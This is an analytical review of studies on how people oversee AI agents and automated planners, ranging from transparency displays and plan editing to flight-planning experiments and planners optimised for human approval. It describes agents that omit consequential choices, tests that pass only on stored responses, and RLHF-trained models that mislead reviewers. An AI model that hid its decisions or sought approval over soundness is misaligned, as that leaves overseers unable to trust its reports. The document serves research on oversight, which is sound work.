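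*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports a more favourable result from an experiment on planning missions for several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a program offered a first-choice plan and a second. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display revealed more about the program's reasoning, participants performed better and trusted the program more.

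That setting suits a detailed display particularly well. The operator had information that the program had not used properly, and a second plan was ready if the first failed. The aquarium participants had neither. Showing the planner's reasons will not supply a fact that both the planner and the operator lack.

### What changed time, accuracy or confidence

Most of these displays changed how long people looked or how they felt about the result, but fewer changed how many errors they caught.

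| Change to the display | What changed | What did not change, or is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions instead of a flowchart | More wrong answers caught, more time spent | Different tasks may explain the difference |
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace | Errors found faster, confidence higher | Catch rate the same, at 13 of 24 |
| Odds of landing, with or without reasons | Trust higher, less checking | No wrong advice to catch |
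| The planner's factors and weights, with checklists | Confidence in one's own choices higher | No measure of errors caught |
| Reasons, when the operator knew only the current route | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted | Ambiguous details undid some of the benefit |
| Reasons, when the operator knew both routes | Little change in wrong suggestions accepted | Results depended more on the individual |

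The clearest gain in accuracy came from giving operators information they lacked. Reorganising what was already in the trace made review faster and operators more confident. The faster review is useful if the catch rate stays the same, but there is a risk that an organisation will take the higher confidence as evidence of better review and give operators less time or more plans to approve.

### Choices the agent did not report

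Many of the facts missing from an agent's display are about choices the agent made. For example, an agent might change how a program scores its results, pass all the existing tests, and report that the work is complete. The report is accurate but omits the scoring change, so the user will misinterpret the scores.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such choices and point to the evidence. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks. In one set, the researchers deleted requirements from the task description, and the model must find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers. In another, they changed five behaviours in each program without causing any existing test to fail.

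The third set uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The model receives the session only up to that objection and must identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one example, a clean-up step could delete data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also propose organising the record as an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For each activity in a recorded session, a program groups the entries into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. It then connects related groups and links every item to its source. This stage follows fixed rules and uses no language model. A language model then reads the organised record, names the decision and cites the entries that support its finding.

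With the raw record, eight models cited at least one correct entry in 34 to 55 per cent of the real sessions. Every model improved with the graph, and the range rose to 37 to 61 per cent. Models were worse at finding evidence in long records. The average for three of them fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions.

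So a language model, like a person, can miss a decision buried in a full record. The graph reduces the problem, but a monitor that misses about four decisions in ten can't replace the user's own review. If the display highlights only what the monitor has found, the user may assume that nothing else needs attention.

The scores also depend on there being something to find. Every real session contains a decision that needs confirmation, and the instructions tell the model so. In ordinary use, many sessions will contain nothing important, and a monitor that always raised an issue would recreate the problem of too many prompts.

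Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused stored responses. In another, a new method beat the old one, but the two had been given unequal search budgets. Codex disclosed all five problems with the added review and none without it.

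These cases show that a useful display would say "The test reused a stored response, so the live connection remains untested" instead of "The connection test passed," which gives the user nothing to decide and encourages them to move on. But the researchers adapted the five tasks from known problems, and the benchmark scores measure how models perform, so it is unclear whether people catch more errors when they receive such warnings. The third Magentic-UI study is a reason for caution, because highlighted evidence made participants faster and more confident but did not lead them to catch a larger share of errors.

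### Before the plan runs

The second and third Magentic-UI studies tested review after the run, so their results may not apply to a plan that has not started. A flowchart did badly because it hid mistakes in how the agent carried out its steps, and there are no such mistakes before the run. A flowchart's ability to reveal a missing step would matter more at that point. None of these studies compared the displays on unexecuted plans.

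In a list of requirements, a green tick shown before the run can only mean that the plan includes a step intended to meet the requirement. The operator might read it as proof that the requirement will be met, so the display should use one mark for requirements that have a planned step and another for those confirmed as met.

The plan that moves a copy of a database shows what the operator could usefully see before approving it. The entries below are invented.

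| Type of entry | What the display shows | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The backup must be complete before the move starts | Whether the plan tests the backup first |
| Assumption | The copy is separate from the live database | What the planner's account has permission to change |
| Alternative | Working on the live database would run 10 minutes faster | Whether the time saved is worth the risk to the original |
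| Still unknown | Whether the new server will have every row | Whether the plan pauses after the move to compare the row counts |

The operator can read this in a minute or two, and each entry leads to a question they can answer. The assumption matters most because the case for this plan depends on it. The display should therefore take the account's permissions directly from the database server. If the planner supplied them, the operator could see two wrong entries that agreed.

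## The operator's part in making the plan

In most of the experiments so far, the operator judged a proposal or result that the machine had finished. An operator can also take part earlier, by working out a plan before seeing the machine's, editing the machine's proposal, or correcting actions one by one during the run. People who help make a plan should understand it better, so they might catch more of its errors. But they also add errors of their own, and making a plan takes longer than approving one.

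### Three versions of a flight planner

Airline crews often have to change their route in the air because of storms, traffic or a closed runway. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how much of this work a computer should do. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours, solved the same four problems. Each used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version.

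Every version had a map showing the aircraft, its route, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. Pilots could compare up to four routes by arrival time, fuel and distance.

| Version | What the pilot could do | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Build a route by clicking one navigation point after another | Calculated altitudes, fuel and arrival time |
| Constraints | Sketch, or set limits on turbulence and rain | Also found the shortest route within those limits, on request |
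| Automatic suggestion | Use both of those tools | Also proposed a route with no forecast turbulence or rain at the start of each problem |

### A route between two storms

One problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Scattered thunderstorms along the way reached as high as 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When the computer had to avoid all turbulence and rain, its shortest route went east, through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged, but the program treated the forecast as certain and therefore the gap as safe. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer recommended a western route instead, which the researchers considered clearly better.

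One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route in the end, compared with three of the ten who could set constraints and four of the ten who received it as an automatic suggestion.

Smith, McCoy and colleagues say in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 30 per cent of the time if the design had no effect.

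The pilots who accepted the suggestion had considered it first. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who set constraints. Several pilots in the automatic group plotted the western route, saw moderate turbulence in the forecast for its last third, and rejected it. They took the eastern route because they had no other plausible one.

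These pilots examined the alternative more critically than the suggestion. They ruled out the western route on a single criterion and never asked whether the suggested eastern route was worse overall. One had compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. After the session he said he would prefer the western route, although he had just chosen the eastern one.

Sketching did not always prevent the mistake either. The one sketching pilot who chose the route between the two storms had picked, at each navigation point, the next leg that looked furthest from a storm. Each choice was reasonable, but together they led him into the gap, and he never compared the whole route with a western one.

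### How a finished route changed the question

The San Antonio flight involved a bad suggestion, but a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook gives stronger evidence that a suggestion changes how pilots assess the situation. A solid line of storms blocked the route, and all 30 pilots decided to go round it to the north. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it recommended, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed further north. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

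Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one navigation point north of the storm. Pilots who were sketching a route had to choose the next leg there, so they looked at a close-up of the map, where one possible leg ran near the storm's forecast position. This led them to wonder what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Pilots with a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, checked the fuel and arrival time, and accepted it.

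Both groups had the same weather data, and about equally many pilots in each looked at the radar. But the sketching pilots were thinking about where the storm might go, while most of the pilots given a finished route were checking whether the route touched it on the map. Overreliance would describe this result without explaining it. The pilots given a finished route may have trusted the computer no more than the sketching pilots did, but they had no reason to zoom in on the one leg where the forecast mattered.

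Older research on how people plan fits this explanation. Smith and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, who found that people planning a day of errands move between the general plan and its details, and change one when they notice something in the other. A pilot who receives a complete route can think only about the general plan because the computer has already filled in the details.

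When the researchers made their predictions for the Northbrook flight, they too did not adequately consider that the storm might move. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not realise that the same applied to this flight until they saw the results.

However, none of the northern routes was wrong, so the Northbrook flight shows only that sketching made pilots more cautious. Only the San Antonio flight tests whether that caution helped them avoid a bad plan.

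### The price of sketching

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the better route went north of the storm, where there were tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched routes went south into headwinds, on a route that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. All but one of the other 20 pilots went north. Three of the pilots who sketched routes never opened the wind map.

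Sketching could have far worse results than that. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each tried six routes before settling on one, a delay that would be a serious problem in a cockpit if the decision were urgent.

A rough calculation shows when sketching is worth these costs. Suppose the Joliet flight is typical of flights where the computer's suggestion is good, and the San Antonio flight is typical of those where it is bad. Compared with the automatic version, sketching then adds an average of 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 minutes when the suggestion is good, and lowers the chance of a bad route from 40 to 10 per cent when it is bad. If s is the share of suggestions that are bad and H is the harm from a bad route, in minutes, sketching is worthwhile when

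0.30 × s × H > 3.2 × (1 − s)

If one suggestion in 20 is bad, H has to be more than about 200 minutes. Avoiding a flight into a severe storm could easily be worth more than that. If only one suggestion in 200 is bad, H has to be more than about 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours. The better the planner, the harder it is to justify making people plan for themselves, unless a bad plan could be catastrophic. The calculation leaves out the pilot's own time and depends on a difference of three pilots, so it is only a guide to the trade-off.

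Pilots also disagree about what makes a good route, which is another reason to let them build their own. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a third of them chose a southern route that used about 2 per cent more fuel and took three minutes longer than the northern one, mostly to stay clear of a storm moving north-east. Neither choice was wrong, but a planner that minimises fuel will keep offering the northern route to pilots who don't want it.

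Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the choice to the pilot. Pilots would have a reason to look closely at the weather near both routes as they compared them, but would not have to search for an efficient route by hand. Layton and colleagues warn that pilots might consider only the routes shown and miss a better one. The experiment did not test this design, so its effect on errors is unknown.

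### Editing an AI assistant's plan

An AI agent's plan is usually a list of steps in plain language, so a user can accept some and change others. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people from an online platform. Participants supervised an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, as it carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan.

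The researchers divided participants among four conditions, based on whether they could edit the plan and whether they oversaw the agent's run. Those who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who oversaw the run could approve each action, give feedback on it, or specify a different one.

Three of the assistant's six plans were correct and three had flaws. The table gives the researchers' average rating of plan quality and the share of runs with a correct result.

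| Measure | Plan as written, automatic run | Plan as written, user oversees run | Edited plan, automatic run | Edited plan, user oversees run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

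People who both edited the plan and oversaw the run had the most correct results overall, but their lead was not statistically significant.

In the currency task, editors struggled to find a flaw in the plan even though they had the right tool to fix it. The user wanted to buy euros and also to sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Only about one editor in ten got a correct result, although the tutorial had explained this rule and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step in two. Across all tasks, participants used the split button 126 times and the delete button 394 times.

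Among participants who had to use the plans as written, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted the flawed ones to produce a correct outcome, depending on the task and condition. The researchers also measured whether trust was calibrated, meaning that a person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. About half of judgements met this standard, whether or not people could edit the plans. One participant explained that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

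### Edits that made a good plan worse

The alarm plan was correct as the assistant wrote it. After people edited it, its average rating fell from 5 to 4.3 in the group with automatic runs and to 4.8 in the group that oversaw the runs. With automatic runs, correct results fell from 95 to 75 per cent. When the researchers left out the cases in which editing had made the plan worse, 94 per cent of the results were correct, so the bad edits account for nearly all of the fall.

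Participants used the buttons most often to delete steps, and one called the plans "far, far too detailed". Some of these deletions may have removed information the agent needed. A line that looks redundant to a reader can contain the time or date for setting an alarm, and the editing screen didn't show which action each step would produce.

The figures may also understate the damage, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. This is a common way to remove careless responses, but it also removed the people whose edits did the most harm.

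Whether editing helps depends on how often the original plan is flawed. With automatic runs, editing improved results by 10 percentage points on the currency task, where the plan was flawed, and worsened them by 20 on the alarm task, where the plan was good. If those two tasks were typical, editing would help only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. When people also oversaw the run, the gain was 13 points and the loss was 7, which lowers the threshold to about 35 per cent. Both tasks are extreme cases, since they showed the clearest effects of editing. But the calculation shows why editing can help with a weak planner and do harm with a good one.

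A planner can catch some bad edits by checking each action's preconditions. Take the robot that inspects a valve and then turns it. If an operator deletes the drive to the valve, the planner can report that the robot will not be in position for the remaining steps. If the operator deletes the inspection instead, the planner will find no error, because its model doesn't require an inspection before the robot turns the valve. Rechecking the plan after each edit therefore won't catch the removal of a safeguard that the model doesn't include.

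### Taking part during the run

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. People who oversaw the run could override that choice, which raised the share of correct results from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent. This was the only task where overseeing the run significantly improved the result.

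Faults of this kind are common enough to limit how much improving the plan can help. Of 717 runs that started from a top-rated plan, about a third produced a wrong result. Nearly all of these failed because the agent entered a wrong value or couldn't produce a valid action, so an operator reviewing the plan would have found nothing to correct.

People overseeing a run may be unable to correct an error if the plan is already fixed. In the currency task, people who had to use the plan as written could see that one of the two transactions was missing but could not add a step for it. None of them got a correct result. He and colleagues recommend letting users change the plan and the actions together, and showing the agent's expected action beside each step during editing.

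Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and overseeing the run increased effort. People who did both needed so much longer that the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the planned 30.

Participants who edited the plan also became less confident in it, and those who oversaw the run became less confident in how it had gone. Lower confidence seems appropriate when about half of the results are wrong, but it didn't help people tell a good plan from a bad one.

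### Questions that make people think about the plan

Another way to involve people is to ask them a question about the plan before they can continue. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts the user to make them think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks.

For the assumptions question, participants picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in including it, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. For the what-if question, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. One group received the assumptions question, another the what-if question, a third both, and a fourth neither.

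Three of the plans contained a seeded error: a wrong step in the plan for analysing product reviews, a missing step in the plan for reorganising council minutes, and irrelevant steps in the plan for summarising a news article. Each error carried over into the draft, which participants read along with the plan before they answered the question. The experiment therefore tested whether thinking about a plan helps people review finished work. It can't show whether the same questions would help someone who has to approve a plan before it runs.

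People accepted flawed work least often with the assumptions question and most often with the what-if question. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no question. The results support the claim that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, but not Ghosh and colleagues' broader conclusion that it reduced overreliance most effectively. The what-if question may have made people's judgement worse.

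In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the odds of a correct judgement with the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds with no question, which would mean the question did harm. But the same analysis also shows people doing better on tasks with seeded errors, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would appear if the analysis had swapped right and wrong answers, in which case the assumptions question would have been significantly better than no question. Until someone resolves the conflict, designers can't count on the question to reduce overreliance.

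Asking the questions added little to people's overall workload, which did not differ significantly between the four groups. People rated the assumptions question as less demanding than the two questions together, but found the pair more helpful than either question alone. The pair did not significantly improve their judgements.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a question might help. Only four of them read the plan before the draft. The questions prompted the others to return to steps they had skipped, and often to the source text. One participant had skimmed the analysis of product reviews and didn't know how to start checking it. The question about assumptions led them to a step where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. But another participant said the what-if question interrupted their train of thought.

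GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the plan, also wrote the list of possible assumptions. If the model left out an assumption, the participant had to think of it without help. A list like this is most useful to someone who already has their own idea of what the plan should contain.

### What the operator does before seeing the plan

The flight experiment suggests that an operator should think about the problem before seeing a finished plan. RADAR, a research planner, follows this approach by supporting a person's own planning. Such support could avoid some of the drawbacks of sketching. On the Joliet flight, for example, a program could have warned the pilots about the headwinds on the southern route while leaving them to consider where the storm might go.

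A stronger claim is that people catch more errors by taking part in each step than by reviewing the work later. PISTA, an agent for spreadsheets, allows this kind of participation, but its main study had only 16 people. A sample that small can show how people use such a tool, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often they catch errors. For example, if eight of 16 people in one group caught an error and twelve of 16 in another group did, the catch rates would be 50 and 75 per cent, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

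The larger study of everyday tasks only modestly supports the claim. People who oversaw the run did no better overall when they had to use the plan as written, but did 9 percentage points better when they could edit it. The study also compared participation with letting the agent run alone, although the real alternative is often a careful review at the end. A fair test would give reviewers the same extra time that participation takes. Neither the flight experiment nor the study of everyday tasks made that comparison.

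A quicker way for the operator to take part would be to write down a few requirements before the planner displays anything. For the overnight database move, these might be that the original must survive, that nobody may write to the database during the copy, and that someone must compare the row counts before the switch. Writing them would take a minute or two, and the operator could then look for each one in the plan. The planner's proposal could not influence the list, because the operator would not have seen it yet. The list would still miss anything the operator had not thought of, and nobody has tested whether people who write one catch more errors than people who only read the plan.

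## Plans selected because people approve them

A planner may compare thousands of plans before showing one to the operator, and it can choose partly by how likely the operator is to approve each plan. A company might train the planner on records of plans that people accepted, or have it predict the operator's decision and show only plans likely to be approved. The planner is then optimising for the same approval that is used to check its plans.

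### The argument

Three claims make up the argument that this weakens review:

- The process that produces plans favours the ones people approve.
- People approve plans partly for how they look, and a plan can look better than it is.
- A wider search, or longer training, finds more plans that look better than they are.

If all three hold, then the harder a planner searches, the less an approval reveals about the plan.

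This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate plans contain a serious fault, and that the operator would notice eight of those and approve the other 92 plans. An operator who sees candidates at random catches 80 per cent of the faulty plans. If a filter with no information about faults then predicts the operator's decisions perfectly and discards every plan the operator would reject, the operator approves everything that arrives and catches none of the faulty plans, because the only ones left are those the operator would miss.

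So far the filter has done no harm and has saved the operator some time. Two of the 92 remaining plans are faulty, or 2.2 per cent, the same share as if the operator had read all 100. The danger at this stage is that the company thinks it has two layers of protection when it has one.

The damage starts when the planner searches the approvable plans for something else, such as low cost. Suppose a plan with a hidden fault is always cheaper than a sound one, because it leaves out a safeguard. The cheapest of n approvable plans is then faulty if any of the n is:

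chance of a faulty plan = 1 − (90/92)ⁿ

| Approvable plans compared | Chance that the cheapest is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 89% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row. If the planner's objective were unrelated to hidden faults, the chance would stay at 2.2 per cent however many plans the planner compared. The result therefore depends largely on whether the objective favours faults the operator can't see, as it does in the database example, where leaving out checks makes a plan faster.

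### Whether planners select for approval

Many planners choose plans without regard to whether people will approve them. The carrier deck planner minimises weighted completion times, and given the same priorities and suggestions it would return the same schedule however careful the operator was. Its schedules can be wrong, but no step in the process selects for errors that are hard to notice.

People's approval can still affect which plan is selected, even when the algorithm doesn't use it. An operator who keeps requesting schedules until one looks right is selecting by appearance, and so is a designer who adjusts the weights until the complaints stop. These choices number a few dozen at most, so the selection pressure is much weaker than when a language model is trained on thousands of human choices.

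Designers can also choose not to rank plans by predicted approval, though such ranking is hard to avoid entirely. In design notes for a planning program, Eli, a contributor to an online forum on AI, describes a system that generates up to millions of plans and ranks them with a model of the user. Eli almost wrote that the system would rank plans by how likely the user was to approve them, but realised that this would reward deceiving the user, and instead chose how much the user would like them. This is a better target, but the ranking still comes from a model of the user, and one of the unsolved problems Eli lists is how to stop the planner from finding plans that exploit the model's blind spots.

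### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people approve plans partly for their looks. In the study, 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions with the help of plans from four language models of the time. The models produced two plans for each question, varying the detail, number of steps and strategy. Participants first chose the plan that looked more likely to help them answer quickly and correctly, or called it a tie. They then had three minutes to answer using one of the two plans, assigned at random and shown one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia.

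The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts. To work out which plan in each pair helped more, they could not simply compare average scores, since better problem-solvers might have received one plan by chance. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

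Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. When γ is 1, a person whose skill is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and a person one unit below it succeeds 27 per cent of the time. A similar formula covers the time people take to answer correctly. When two plans are for the same question, the one with the lower β helped more.

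The table shows how often each method picked the more helpful plan. A coin toss would score 50 per cent. The reward models are programs, mostly trained on people's preferences, that score a language model's outputs. Developers use them to train other models.

| Way of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most participants preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o judged more helpful | 58.7% | 56.3% |
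| The plan with the higher score, for six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| The plan that worked better for an AI agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 300 questions, the margin of error on participants' choices is about six percentage points, so they may have chosen slightly better than chance or no better. In 129 cases, most participants preferred the less helpful plan.

Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so some of the "more helpful" labels must be wrong, and nobody could match those except by luck. But the labels aren't pure noise, because the AI agent's success predicted them fairly well on trivia. Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the labels. Because the program assigned plans at random, they could compare people who received the plan they had preferred with people who received the other one. The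 two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed.

In both maths and trivia, participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. Neither feature had a detectable connection with which plan helped in maths. But shorter plans did help in trivia, so the paper's general statement that brevity fails to predict helpfulness holds only for maths.

People were also misled by how familiar a plan looked. One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game, given her season total and her other shots. Most participants preferred the plan that followed the usual advice, which is to work out the season's three-pointers first and divide by the number of games at the end. People who received that plan were right 30 per cent of the time, while everyone who received the plan that worked game by game was right. In another case, people were given a plan to search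 for a film director's "biggest box office hit". This sounded livelier than "major films" but led several of them to the wrong page.

An operator might do better than these participants, who had little reason to study the plans because their choice did not affect which one they received. The test also included some pairs where one plan was clearly wrong, and the researchers excluded only seven people for failing these and other attention checks. People can usually reject a plainly bad plan, but the participants were poor at ranking two plausible ones, which is the kind of choice that remains after a planner has discarded the implausible ones.

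Unlike an operator, the participants also carried out the plans themselves. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures with the least helpful plans, most came from carrying out a correct step badly, which a reader checking the plan for wrong steps would not have caught. The experiment shows that how good a plan looks can differ from how good it is. It did not train or select any planner on people's choices, so it leaves open what a wider search would find.

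### What a wider search finds

The best objection to this argument is that good plans tend to look good, so a search for good-looking plans should also find better ones. In simple cases, the objection is correct. Suppose a plan's appearance is the sum of its merit and its surface appeal, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The best-looking of 10 plans will on average look 2.2 units better than a typical plan and be 1.1 units better. The best-looking of 1,000 will on average look 4.6 units better and be 2.3 units better. The wider search doubles the gap between looks and merit, but the operator still gets a better plan on average.

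A wider search can leave the operator worse off only if the features that make a plan look appealing also make it less sound, as when a plan is short because it lacks a check. The outcome also depends on whether the planner can find sound plans, and whether the person or program judging them has the facts to recognise one.

Research on training from human feedback illustrates the second condition. This training teaches a language model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for people's judgement, such as a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the training raised people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. In their study, reviewers with a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24.1 percentage points for questions about a story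 and 18.3 for programs.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories. When they repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text, the reward rose and accuracy rose with it, from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or retrain a model on the programming task. They accept that optimising for people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has already happened in products tuned on users' reactions.

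In the original set-up, the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise one, so the model could score highly only by arguing persuasively. When both had the story, answering correctly was an effective way to score well. An operator whose display omits the deciding fact is like the reward model without the story. Training a planner on that operator's approvals can teach it what a convincing plan looks like but not how to handle the missing fact.

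### A tool that only displays plans

Writers on AI risk were arguing about plan review long before today's AI agents existed. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, distinguished a tool from an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and the alternatives and lets the user decide.

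His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. If drivers dislike it, they can change the settings and look at another. Because such a program doesn't use its display to pursue a goal, he saw "no reason to expect" trickery from it. He argued that a very intelligent machine built this way would be far safer than one that took actions itself.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered that reporting a plan to the user is not a trivial step. If a chess computer recommends a move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer treatment, people may not even be able to confirm that it folds into the protein the planner predicts. The system therefore needs a standard for choosing what to tell the user, and Yudkowsky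 showed how several natural standards could go wrong.

| Standard for a good report | What could score well |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about the outcome are accurate | A prediction that comes true because the user believes it |
| The outcome is good by the planner's measure | A false statement that leads the user to bring the outcome about |
| The user is happy | Persuading the user to take drugs |

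A reader gave an example of the first problem. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies as a result, so the prediction comes true and the disease is eliminated at no cost.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the display needn't be optimised. A fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about its effects, with no score for how the user reacts. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could choose which effects to mention. A plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a program without the information that people value music may not list this effect. If it lists every effect, the list will be too long for anyone to read in full.

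A fixed display removes one source of pressure, because it isn't adjusted to win approval. The diamond on the carrier deck display is fixed in this way, and it doesn't make the planner's plans look better than they are. But its designers had to choose four things for it to show, and they left out fuel margin.

Karnofsky suggested that people examine the tool's plan and, if it looks destructive, adjust the program until the plan looks safe and desirable. This selects plans for their appearance, even if the display is fixed and honest and the system contains no agent. How much this matters depends on whether the adjustments correct the flaw or only stop the reviewer's objections. If a reviewer finds that a plan deletes a backup and the programmer corrects the planner's model of backups, the next plan should be better. If the programmer only changes settings until the reviewer stops objecting,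 the plan may still delete the backup in a way the reviewer doesn't recognise. Karnofsky also wanted people to carry out the approved plans and automate more only after repeated success, which tests the plans' results as well as their appearance.

### Short plans in the operator's own terms

A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off. One principle in the literature on corrigible design is that a machine's solutions should have reasonably short descriptions, though not the shortest possible, in concepts the operators already use. The operators could then read what the machine is going to do instead of relying on an account of it.

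The shortest possible description is a bad goal because pushing one quality to its limit tends to harm others. The shortest description of the database move is "move the database", which leaves out everything worth checking. The next shortest might describe a plan that is short because it never tests the backup. Even if nobody set brevity as a goal, a planner trained on approval would drift this way if operators like short plans as much as the participants in the maths and trivia study did.

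A simple plan differs from an explanation written to win approval. Suppose the machine's plan consists of five named steps, such as "copy the database" and "compare the row counts", and the machine will run those steps. An operator who reads the steps has read the plan. Now suppose the plan is a 5,000-line script that nobody can follow, and a second process writes a paragraph about it and revises the paragraph until the operator reports that they understand. The paragraph may be accurate, but the process succeeds just as well if the operator only feels that they understand. A paragraph that describes a sensible-sounding process can mislead the operator just as the flowchart of an agent's work did.

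Choosing an explicable plan, like choosing a simple one, changes what the machine does as well as the text that accompanies the plan. An explicable plan is meant to resemble the one the operator expected, whereas a plan that uses the operator's concepts can be a complete surprise as long as the operator can follow it.

Accepting only plans that can be described briefly could rule out some good solutions, possibly including a protein that cures a cancer. When a plan has no short description, an operator can refuse it or find evidence that doesn't depend on understanding it, such as a laboratory test.

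Another objection to principles of this kind is that some are useful to designers but dangerous as targets for the machine. A designer who wants understandable plans can choose a planner that builds them from named actions with stated preconditions. If the designer instead puts a measure of understanding into the planner's objective, the search will favour whatever improves the score. The planner could produce soothing prose to raise operators' ratings, or pack five steps into one vague line to reduce a word count.

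The same applies to the advice that a machine should stop and report an error whenever something looks wrong. The advice is sound for a designer, but a team that keeps only the versions that stop least often will gradually and unintentionally select machines that fail to report their errors.

The objection is most serious for measures that depend on the operator's reaction. Limits that another program can enforce, such as requiring every step to come from a fixed list of actions, are safer. Stopping the search early also helps. In the example with hidden faults, a planner that accepts the first adequate plan has a 2.2 per cent chance of choosing a faulty one, compared with 89 per cent for a planner that picks the cheapest of 100. However, the operator loses any savings the longer search would have found.

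### Separate systems that propose, criticise and act

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposes dividing the work so that no single system both makes a plan and carries it out. He calls this an open agency, in contrast to a single agent whose plans may be hidden inside it. For a large task such as building a factory or developing a drug, the work would go through four stages:

1. People set the goal, the budget and other limits.
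2. Several generative models, such as language models, propose different plans.
3. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one with their help.
4. Systems built for particular tasks carry out the plan in small steps, while others monitor the results so that people can revise it.

This arrangement answers part of the argument about approval, because the operator no longer sees only one polished proposal, and a plan has to survive criticism as well as look good. Small steps also provide evidence of whether the plan is good while there is still time to stop. For narrow tasks like driving, however, Drexler considers a single agent efficient and unproblematic, since a car has to react faster than a group of programs could.

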